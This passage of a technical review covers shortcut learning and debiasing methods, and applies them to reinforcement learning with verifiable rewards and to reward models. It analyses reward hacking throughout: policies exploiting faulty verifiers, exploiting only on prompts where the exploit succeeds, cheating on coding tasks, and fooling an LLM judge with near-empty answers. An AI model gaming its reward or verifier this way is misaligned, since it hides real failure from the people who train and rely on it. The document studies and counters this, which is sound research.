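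Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A network trained on images with altered textures gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more. However, its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network, which suggests the opposite.

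One debiasing method alters the cue that each known shortcut relies on, for example by pasting watermarks onto random images. It needs a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts that language models pick up from examples in a prompt, lists dealing with coexisting shortcuts as an open problem, and a harder one when the shortcuts are unknown.

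### Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

Methods that infer the groups must somehow decide which feature is the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot settle this in general. Their example has a label with two values and two features, the shape and the colour of a digit:

| | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% |
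| Only shape matches | 11.25% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

These data could have arisen in two ways. In the first, shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and shape matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, both processes produce exactly the shares in the table. An algorithm that sees only the mixture must treat both cases the same way, so it will choose the wrong feature in at least one.

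If the examples carry a label for the half they came from, the ambiguity disappears, because only the spurious feature's link with the label changes between the halves. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) uses such labels to look for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions and tested them on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracies in percent:

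| Method | Environment labels | Shape is the real feature | Colour is the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each method without environment labels did well on one version and badly on the other. EIIL failed when ERM had learned the real feature, as it had in Creager and colleagues' own tests. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin found that one training record can fit both an accurate verifier and a faulty one.

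Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from other information that comes with the data, such as the time or place of each recording. This works only if the spurious correlation varies with that information. Otherwise the engineer has to assume which feature is spurious.

### Requirements and failures by method

| Method | Information needed | When it fails | How the failure shows |
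|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for training and validation | The network fits all its training data, or a group is too small | Near-perfect training accuracy in every group but low worst-group accuracy in validation |
| Product of experts | A known artifact and a bias-only model for it | The shortcut solves every training example, or a second shortcut remains | Gradients close to zero, or lower accuracy on a test for the second shortcut |
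| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, EIIL | Some group labels for validation | The first model learns the task before the shortcut, or many labels are wrong | A sample of the upweighted examples contains few bias-conflicting ones, or many mislabelled ones |
| Balanced subsampling | Group labels for training and validation | The smallest group is too small to learn the task from, or the shortcut affects few examples | Worst-group accuracy barely above that of ERM |
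| Last-layer retraining | A small group-labelled set that the network has not trained on | The earlier layers never learned the task | Low accuracy on new balanced data even after retraining |

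## Reweighting prompts in reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the training examples that group DRO and Just Train Twice would reweight are prompts, so a group is a set of prompts. Group DRO then looks for the policy that earns the most in its worst group:

max_π min_g (1/n_g) Σ_{x in g} E[r(x, y)]

Here n_g is the number of prompts in group g, y is a rollout that the policy π samples for prompt x, and r is the verifier's reward.

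### An exploit that works on every prompt

If the verifier accepts an exploit on every prompt, a policy that always uses the exploit earns the maximum reward of 1 on each one. Its weighted average reward is therefore also 1, however the prompts are grouped and weighted. A policy that never uses the exploit and solves each prompt 60% of the time averages 0.6, so no choice of weights gives it the higher reward.

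Weights don't help within a prompt either. If a correct rollout and an exploit both have an advantage of +1.73, tripling the prompt's weight gives both +5.20. In the KL-regularized optimum, a weight of w changes the factor on accepted responses from exp(1/β) to exp(w/β) for both correct answers and exploits. In the earlier example, where the optimum had 79% correct answers and 16% exploits, doubling the weight gives 83% and 17%, which is still about five correct answers for every exploit.

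A worst-case method could still help if it varied the reward function instead of the prompts. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this by training against an adversarially chosen reward function.

### An exploit that fails on some prompts

Now suppose the verifier accepts the exploit on 9 prompts in 10 and correctly rejects it on the rest. The table compares three policies, with the rejecting prompts as a separate group:

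| Policy | Reward where the exploit works | Reward where it fails | Average reward | Worst-group reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Always exploits | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| Exploits only where it works | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 6% |

A policy that always exploits earns a higher average reward than an honest one, but a lower worst-group reward. In this case, group DRO can work as it does on Waterbirds, because the prompts where the exploit is rejected act like bias-conflicting examples.

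The groups have to separate those prompts from the rest, though not perfectly. If the exploit fails on a share s of a group's prompts, a policy that always exploits earns 1 − s there, which is below 0.6 when s exceeds 0.4. In random groups, about 10% of the prompts would reject the exploit, so the same policy would still earn about 0.9 in every group. With fixed weights, each rejecting prompt would need more than six times the weight of each other prompt to bring that policy's average reward below 0.6.

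The third policy is harder to deal with because it has learned which prompts the exploit works on. It ties with the honest policy on worst-group reward and beats it on average reward, even though 94% of its answers are wrong. A policy can learn this if the prompt indicates whether the exploit will work. With the checker that accepted answers off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, for example, a policy can often tell from the question that the answer will be large. Group DRO then doesn't favour the honest policy, and any weight left on the prompts where the exploit works rewards the exploit. Classifiers don't have this problem on correctly labelled data, because a network that used the background only where it matched the bird would still label every image correctly.

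The extra weight also has to be applied before the exploit takes over. If the policy already uses the exploit in every rollout, all the rollouts for a rejecting prompt earn 0, so their advantages are zero and a larger weight has no effect. Suppose the policy still attempts an honest solution in 1% of its rollouts and succeeds in 60% of those attempts. With eight rollouts per prompt, only about 5% of the rejecting prompts would produce any accepted rollout to learn from.

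Maze experiments come closest to testing the 9-in-10 case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Going straight to the corner earned nearly full reward. Under ordinary training, which draws mazes at fixed rates, the mouse learned to ignore the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had it away from the corner.

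They then had an algorithm choose mazes by *regret*, the best achievable reward minus the reward the current policy earns. Regret is high where the mouse walks past the cheese, so the algorithm chose those mazes more often. This worked even when they made up 1% of the original mix. In a task with keys and chests, however, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable reward badly.

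If some prompts are impossible for every policy, the worst-group reward is 0 for all three policies in the table, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst-case reward can fail for this reason. Regret solves this problem, but it can favor exploiting when the verifier is faulty. The best achievable reward where the exploit works is 1, so the honest policy has a regret of 0.4 there. If 0.6 is the best achievable reward on the rejecting prompts, the policy that exploits selectively has no regret anywhere and would be preferred. The maze experiments avoid this because they assume a reliable reward in the mazes that distinguish the two goals.

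### Just Train Twice with a verifier

In RLVR, the error set of Just Train Twice would contain the prompts where the verifier rejects the first policy's rollouts. A successful exploit earns full reward, so the prompt counts as solved and is left out of the error set. If the exploit works on every prompt and the first policy has learned it, the error set is empty.

The method could work when the exploit succeeds on 9 in 10 prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a first policy that always exploits, the error set would be the 100 prompts where the exploit fails. With λ = 20, these prompts would have 2,000 of the 2,900 units of weight. A policy that always exploits would then earn an average reward of 0.31 on the reweighted prompts, while the honest policy would earn 0.6.

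This depends on the first policy learning the exploit before it learns much of the task, as classifiers usually do with shortcuts. Exploits can also appear partway through training, as in the experiment by Helff and colleagues. A first policy stopped before that point would fail on the prompts that are simply hard. Suppose it honestly solves 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a rare exploit works on all 1,000. The error set would be the 400 hard prompts, and with λ = 20 they would carry 93% of the weight. Correct answers are also rarest on those prompts, so exploits would make up a larger share of the rewarded answers there.

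Errors in the answer key add to the problem. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so the prompt enters the error set and training gives extra weight to the key's wrong answer. Mislabelled images hurt Just Train Twice's performance on Waterbirds in the same way.

### How prompts that reject an exploit affect it elsewhere

Even without reweighting, training on a prompt where the verifier rejects an exploit can make the exploit less likely on other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues measured this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible response.

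The 64 prompts ask for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the response is one of the 100 two-digit strings. The verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string per prompt. Universality ranges from 1/64, when each prompt has its own wrong string, to 1, when all 64 prompts share the same one. The verifier makes the same number of errors in every case, so only universality varies.

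The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 102,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it answered correctly 44% of the time. Li and colleagues had also trained it to produce the wrong strings occasionally. They tracked the wrong string's share of the probability that the policy gives to accepted responses, averaged over prompts. This average, called the *exploit share* here, started at about 0.128.

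The mix of accepted responses stays fixed at the KL-regularized optimum, so the exploit share would remain 0.128 at every universality. Comparing results with this *inheritance baseline* shows what actual training adds. With GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt, the exploit share fell by 0.103 when each prompt had its own wrong string and rose by 0.663 when all prompts shared one. The change crossed zero at a universality of about 0.27.

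**Why universality matters.** Suppose each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the prompt's average reward V, without the division by the standard deviation. Where the verifier accepts the wrong string, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −V. If the policy gives the string the same probability on every prompt, and an update on one prompt carries over equally to all the others, the overall push on a string with universality u is proportional to

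u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes the string more likely while its universality exceeds the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, and less likely afterwards. An exploit that works on 9 in 10 prompts would keep growing until that share reached 90%. Li and colleagues did not test reweighting, but the formula suggests what it could do. Multiplying the weight of the prompts where the verifier rejects the string by w changes the push to u(1 − V) − w(1 − u)V. To reverse the growth of the 9-in-10 exploit, w would have to exceed 9 at V = 0.5, but only 2.25 at V = 0.8.

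These numbers are only a rough guide because the formula covers only the effect of a string on the same string in other prompts, and other effects of the shared parameters were about as large. A more detailed version that used the measured probabilities and the measured carry-over between prompts predicted the direction of the combined cross-prompt effect for 93% of 28 averages but only 70% of individual prompts.

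To check whether shared parameters caused the link between universality and exploit share, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained it on that prompt alone. The link disappeared. With separate copies, the exploit share rose by 0.002 for each doubling of universality, compared with 0.021 in the matched experiment with a shared model. When all prompts had the same wrong string, the separate copies reduced the exploit share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

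A prompt where the verifier rejects an exploit can discourage it only if the policy sometimes produces it there. In the main experiment, a string that worked on one prompt had a starting probability of about 3.3% on that prompt and 0.5% elsewhere, so training on the other prompts discouraged it only weakly. Li and colleagues also trained starting models to produce the same wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and then varied only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. Training from these models suppressed the string at every universality they tested below 1, the highest being 1/2. At a universality of 1, the verifier accepted the string on every prompt, and with a larger step size its probability grew strongly.

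This fits the earlier comparison of policies. Reweighting can correct a policy that tries an exploit on every prompt, because the exploit fails on some of them. It has little effect on a policy that has learned to try the exploit only where it works.

**Step size.** Higher universality led to more exploitation in 10 of 11 combinations of training method and learning rate. The exception was a run with plain gradient descent that diverged. Whether the exploit share rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate. The table gives its change for a shared model under GRPO and under Adam, a common optimizer, here with exact gradients instead of sampled rollouts:

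| Training | Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong string | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

The main GRPO results use the smallest learning rate whose verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best in each run. For Adam, the same rule usually gave a learning rate of 0.001, and the result for a shared string was unclear. The final exploit share in the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median slightly below the starting value.

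A KL penalty moved the results back towards the inheritance baseline, which did not help when training without the penalty would have suppressed the exploit. When each prompt had its own wrong string, raising β to 0.3 stopped the exploit share from falling and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each of 64 prompts. One string was the same for every prompt and the other was specific to the prompt. Removing the shared string fixed 64 errors, as did removing all the prompt-specific ones. At the learning rate their rule selected, true accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared string and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At three times that rate, the gap grew from about 8 points to 38. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

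The 38-point gap at the higher learning rate is better evidence about universality than the 8-point gap at the lower one. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points, partly because the starting model favoured one kind of string. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 32 at the higher learning rate but only 2 at the lower one, and a gap of 2 points could be due to chance.

The experiment gives engineers a reason to look first for wrong answers that the model repeats across many prompts. It is unknown how far the numbers carry over to large language models, because the experiment used a tiny model, the researchers planted the exploits, and a shared exploit meant the same two digits rather than a shared method such as listing the eastbound trains.

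### Group DRO for reasoning models

Group DRO has also been useful in RLVR for a different purpose, getting a policy to learn from harder problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, divide prompts into ten bins by difficulty. To measure a prompt's difficulty, they sample eight rollouts, record whether the verifier accepts at least one, and average the results over recent steps. A prompt with an average of 0.35 goes into the bin for 0.3 to 0.4 and can change bins as the policy improves.

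Each bin has a score S, a running average of its training loss. The method multiplies the advantages of all rollouts in the bin by exp(0.65 · S), within limits. It uses the average loss per prompt, so a bin doesn't gain weight just because it contains many prompts.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct, at each run's best checkpoint:

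| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The last column shows a separate method that samples more rollouts for some bins and fewer for others while keeping the average at four per prompt. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, reweighting raised single-attempt accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

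Panaganti and colleagues did not design the method to prevent exploits, and its groups are poorly suited to that purpose. The verifier's reward determines the bins, so a prompt that the policy exploits looks easy. In the 9-in-10 example, if the policy always exploits, the prompts where the exploit works would be in the top bin and those where it fails would be in the bottom bin. This separates the prompts correctly, but every rollout in the bottom bin would fail, so the advantages there would be zero and multiplying them would have no effect.

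Before that point, the bins may not separate the two kinds of prompt. Suppose half the rollouts use the exploit and the rest are honest attempts with a 60% success rate. A prompt on which the verifier rejects the exploit still has a 94% chance of at least one accepted rollout in eight, so it belongs in the top bin with the others. The two kinds would fall into different bins only once the exploit made up about 58% of rollouts. Panaganti and colleagues list noisy rewards and changes in the verifier among the open problems for their grouping.

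### Group-robust preference optimization

Group DRO can also protect groups of people in preference training, which usually fits a model to the average opinion of its labellers and can therefore neglect a minority. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the loss for the group that the model fits worst. Its method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.

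It builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one. The group-robust version adds a description of the group to each prompt and shifts weight towards groups with a high accumulated loss, much as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm does.

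Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most common answer in a country, and the rejected one was a random alternative. For the language model Gemma-2B, the robust method lowered the loss for the country the model fitted worst and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues note that the method offers little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to fit.

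Preference labels are fixed before training, so this setting resembles classifier training more than RLVR. The weights can keep training from neglecting one group's opinions, but they can't correct a bias that all the groups share. If labellers in every group preferred longer answers regardless of quality, each group's loss would reward length. A group with unreliable labels could also get extra weight, since its loss would stay high.

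Because the prompt describes the group, the model can give each country a different answer, which is the aim here. But with a faulty verifier, the same ability would let a policy behave honestly in one group and exploit the verifier in another.

### Whether extra weight on hard prompts encourages exploits

Group DRO with difficulty bins and Just Train Twice can both shift weight towards prompts that the policy rarely solves. This might encourage exploits, but none of the experiments described here compared exploit rates with and without the extra weight.

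An exploit that is the only success among eight rollouts on a hard prompt already has 4.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt where the verifier accepts six of eight. Tripling the hard prompt's weight raises that ratio to almost 14. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) hypothesizes that hard prompts raise the chance of exploitation because an accepted exploit there is often the only rewarded rollout.

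Some evidence links harder tasks to more exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games with planted exploits and made the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The rate of exploitation rose with difficulty for most models and games. The models were already trained, so the results show a tendency to exploit hard tasks but not how training affects that tendency. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports a training experiment in which limiting the number of correct rollouts that counted in each update made exploits appear sooner, and easier problems prevented them in one of two models.

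Exploits can also be harder to carry out on more difficult problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and all of them cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval ones. The highest cheating rate on LeetCode was 14%.

Extra weight on a prompt probably mostly reinforces the exploit if the verifier accepts it and correct answers are rare, but discourages it if the verifier rejects it and the policy sometimes solves the prompt without it. Early in training, the weights in Panaganti and colleagues' runs favoured prompts that the policy could sometimes solve over the many it could not, rather than simply following difficulty. This would reduce the risk of reinforcing the exploit.

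An engineer who suspects that a particular fixed response exploits the verifier can check before training by submitting that response for every prompt. This measures the exploit's universality and identifies the prompts for which the verifier rejects it, which could then form their own group. If the verifier is a program, using this information to fix its error would usually be simpler.

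## Removing known biases from the reward model or judge

Many verifiers are trained networks. A *reward model* scores each response, and a *judge* is a language model that reads a response and accepts or rejects it. Both can learn shortcuts from labelled data, so the debiasing methods for classifiers apply to them with little change. A verifier that is an exact program, such as a set of unit tests, cannot be retrained, so someone has to patch its code, preferably starting with the errors that a policy can exploit on the most prompts.

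A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A reward model trained on preference pairs is a two-class classifier that predicts the better response from the difference in scores. Its training data also includes pairs that conflict with the bias, such as those in which the shorter response won. However, a repaired reward model faces a harder test than an ordinary classifier, because a policy trained against it can exploit any flaw that raises the score, including flaws that never appear in the test data. An improvement in the trained policy is therefore stronger evidence that the repair worked than higher accuracy on test pairs.

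### Product of experts for response length

People often prefer longer answers, partly because longer answers contain more information, and reward models can learn to favour length itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a product of experts to counter this bias. For a pair of responses, multiplying two models' preference probabilities and rescaling is the same as adding their score differences. As with classifiers, pairs that the bias-only expert already predicts well have little influence on the main expert.

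Shen and colleagues train the bias-only expert to capture length indirectly, by making it likely to learn only simple patterns. It has fewer parameters than the main expert (560 million compared with 7 billion) and a higher learning rate. They also add random noise to its word representations, which obscures the meaning of a response but not its length. The two experts train together, and only the main one scores responses during reinforcement learning. The bias-only expert may also learn simple patterns other than length, including some that reflect real quality.

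Shen and colleagues trained policies against the repaired reward models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average response lengths on one set of prompts, probably in characters, since the limit was 512 tokens. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts |
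|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

With Alpaca, product of experts prevented almost 60% of the increase in length. Human raters gave its policy a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half a win, though they compared only a limited number of responses.

Shen and colleagues also report higher rewards along with the shorter responses, but this was true mainly for BLOOMZ. The LLaMA policy scored lower than the ordinary one on all five reward models they used for evaluation. Some of those models are themselves biased towards longer responses, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse response. The method also only partly removed the rank correlation between length and reward, which fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the LLaMA one.

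### Reweighting with a text-only model

Reward models that score answers to questions about an image can learn to ignore the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied three datasets of preferences between such answers. One of them, POVID, creates rejected answers by adding false details to good ones, so a reward model can learn to penalize extra description without checking it against the image.

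On test data from the dataset they were trained on, text-only reward models came within two points of models that also received the image. Ordinary image-and-text models averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset but only 68.1% on the other two. Answer length explained only part of the problem, since text-only accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

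Their method trains two copies of the reward model at once, one of which never sees the image. It weights the main model's loss on each pair by the same formula as in Learning from Failure, with the text-only model as the biased network:

w = ℓ_T / (ℓ_M + ℓ_T)

where ℓ_T is the text-only model's loss and ℓ_M is the main model's. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the text alone doesn't settle.

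Unlike Learning from Failure, the method needs no special loss to exaggerate the bias, because the text-only model has no other input. A mislabelled pair can still get a large weight, as in other methods that use high loss to identify examples.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on the model's own dataset from 91.4% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues then had a language model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one, but they did not train a policy against the repaired models. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, the language model scored 43.4 without selection. It scored 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, one of the datasets, picked the answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted model picked them. Choosing among 64 answers tests a reward model to some extent, but much less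 than a training run, which can change the answers themselves.

### Penalizing the link between reward and bias

If an engineer can measure the spurious feature, such as response length, the training loss can penalize the reward's dependence on it. The simplest penalty is the correlation between reward and length, but this can miss a curved relationship. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words get rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though the reward depends on length.

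**Bias fitting.** Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first learn the shape of the curve. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. After that, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The small network updates its curve to follow the current rewards, and the reward model minimizes

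loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where r̂ is the small network's prediction and ρ is the correlation between the two. In the three-response example, a well-fitted curve would also be 0, 1, 0, so the correlation would be 1 and the penalty would detect the bias. In their experiments, reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly.

The table gives the percent accuracy of reward models built on two language models. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token.

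| Language model | Method | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| | length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| | bias fitting | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| | length penalty | 79.4 | 51.8 | 67.3 |
| | bias fitting | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on bias-conflicting pairs roughly offset the losses on the others, so the last column alone does not show that the bias was reduced.

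Zhao and colleagues also trained policies, but with direct preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 existing pairs and trained on the new labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, average length fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the win rate against the starting model, corrected for the evaluator's bias toward longer answers, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Because the responses were fixed in advance, training could not uncover new flaws in the reward model. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, in which case zero correlation between reward and length is the wrong target.

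**Causal regularization.** A reward model is *counterfactually invariant* to length if changing only a response's length would not change its score. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, but it is hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without losing content. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore enforces a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution at every length. It sorts responses into bins by length and penalizes the *maximum mean discrepancy* between bins, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in average value over a family of smooth functions.

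The penalty has two versions. The *unconditional* version compares all responses in each bin, while the *conditional* version compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. The difference matters when the spurious feature is more common in good responses. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it. The unconditional version would penalize this model, but the conditional version would not.

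They then trained policies with PPO and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. A prompt with the phrase in 49 of its 50 responses doesn't count towards these figures. The user's suggested answer in these prompts was correct, so the test measures how often the policy repeats a phrase, not whether it endorses false claims.

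The conditional penalty did not always do better than the unconditional one. Wang and colleagues also trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy to at least 97%, from between 59% and 79%. On film reviews that mentioned the concept, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues leave the reason to future work, so an engineer would need to try both.

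**Information-theoretic penalties.** *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use it to penalize what the reward model's internal representation reveals about the bias. A small classifier q looks at the difference between the representations of two responses and guesses which response is longer. For a batch of B pairs with representation differences hᵢ and length labels bᵢ, the penalty is

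(1/B) Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | hᵢ)]

The first term is high when the classifier predicts the labels well. The second averages the same quantity over labels from the whole batch, which shows how well the classifier would do if the labels were unrelated to the representations. If half the labels are "longer" and the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If it always gives each label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. The classifier keeps training alongside the reward model, so it can find any remaining information about length.

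Li and colleagues used PPO to train policies against several repaired reward models, including one based on Shen and colleagues' product-of-experts method. Policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks with the information-theoretic penalty, 63.1% with product of experts and 63.3% with an ordinary open reward model. With a weaker starting model, the scores were 59.3%, 57.9% and 56.9%, in the same order. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, though some of the remaining correlation may be because better answers are longer.

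Li and colleagues tested the reward models themselves for two other biases. In 0.7% of the pairs in one dataset, a response in bold type was wrongly marked as better than the same response in plain type. This was enough for an ordinary reward model to prefer bold in 89.0% of test pairs. With the penalty, the figure was 51.2%, close to the ideal 50%. Deleting the biased pairs instead brought it to 49.0%, but they report that this lowered performance on a general test of reward models.

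*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) divides a representation of the response into a part that depends on the spurious feature and a part that doesn't, then trains the reward model on the second part alone. The paper proves that an ideal learner can recover this second part if the spurious feature takes at least two values and affects the rest of the representation strongly enough. The method discards everything statistically linked to the feature, which could include information about real quality if, for example, the feature is length and better answers tend to be longer.

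Ng and colleagues tested only reward models, using the small language model BERT. They varied how often the added agreement phrase appeared with the correct answer. The lowest accuracy across these settings was 63% for their method, 54% for causal regularization and 47% for an ordinary model, compared with 49% for random scoring, so even the best method was not far above chance.

A proven result also covers unknown biases. If several labellers have different biases but all care about the same real qualities, a learner can in principle find what their judgments share. This fails if every labeller has the same bias, such as a preference for long answers.

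### Adding ties to the training data

An engineer can add *ties* to the training data instead of changing the loss. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, which shows that the feature is irrelevant. A 2026 paper by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues showed that adding ties to direct preference optimization reduces reliance on spurious features. According to the paper, collecting more ordinary preference data doesn't remove the problem, because each new batch contains the same correlation. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

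If m is the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a tie, the loss is the average over both possible winners:

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest at m = 0, where the reward model scores both responses equally. Its derivative with respect to the reward difference m is ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.38 at m = 2 but only 0.05 at m = 0.2. Training on a tie therefore changes the model very little if it already gives the two responses nearly equal scores.

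Moya and colleagues use m to choose ties. They train a model on the ordinary pairs, calculate m for each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute values. Then they train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties. For a simplified model in which rewards are a weighted sum of features, they prove that this selection rule is the best on average among methods that use only m. The proof also assumes that the ties vary in the same way as the ordinary data and that their total weight is small.

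The experiments used a language model with one billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimization. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Features such as building age correlated with better hotels in training but with worse ones in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 chosen ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, emojis correlated with safe responses in training but with unsafe ones in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ties. Choosing ties also improved a small neural reward model by about 7.5 points. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a repaired reward model.

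The method needs a way to change the spurious feature without changing quality. A program can delete emojis or replace irrelevant hotel details, but changing the length of an answer usually changes its content too. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

### Teaching a judge to reject near-empty text

A judge in RLVR typically receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in such judges when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. The policy had learned to produce near-empty responses that contained no solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

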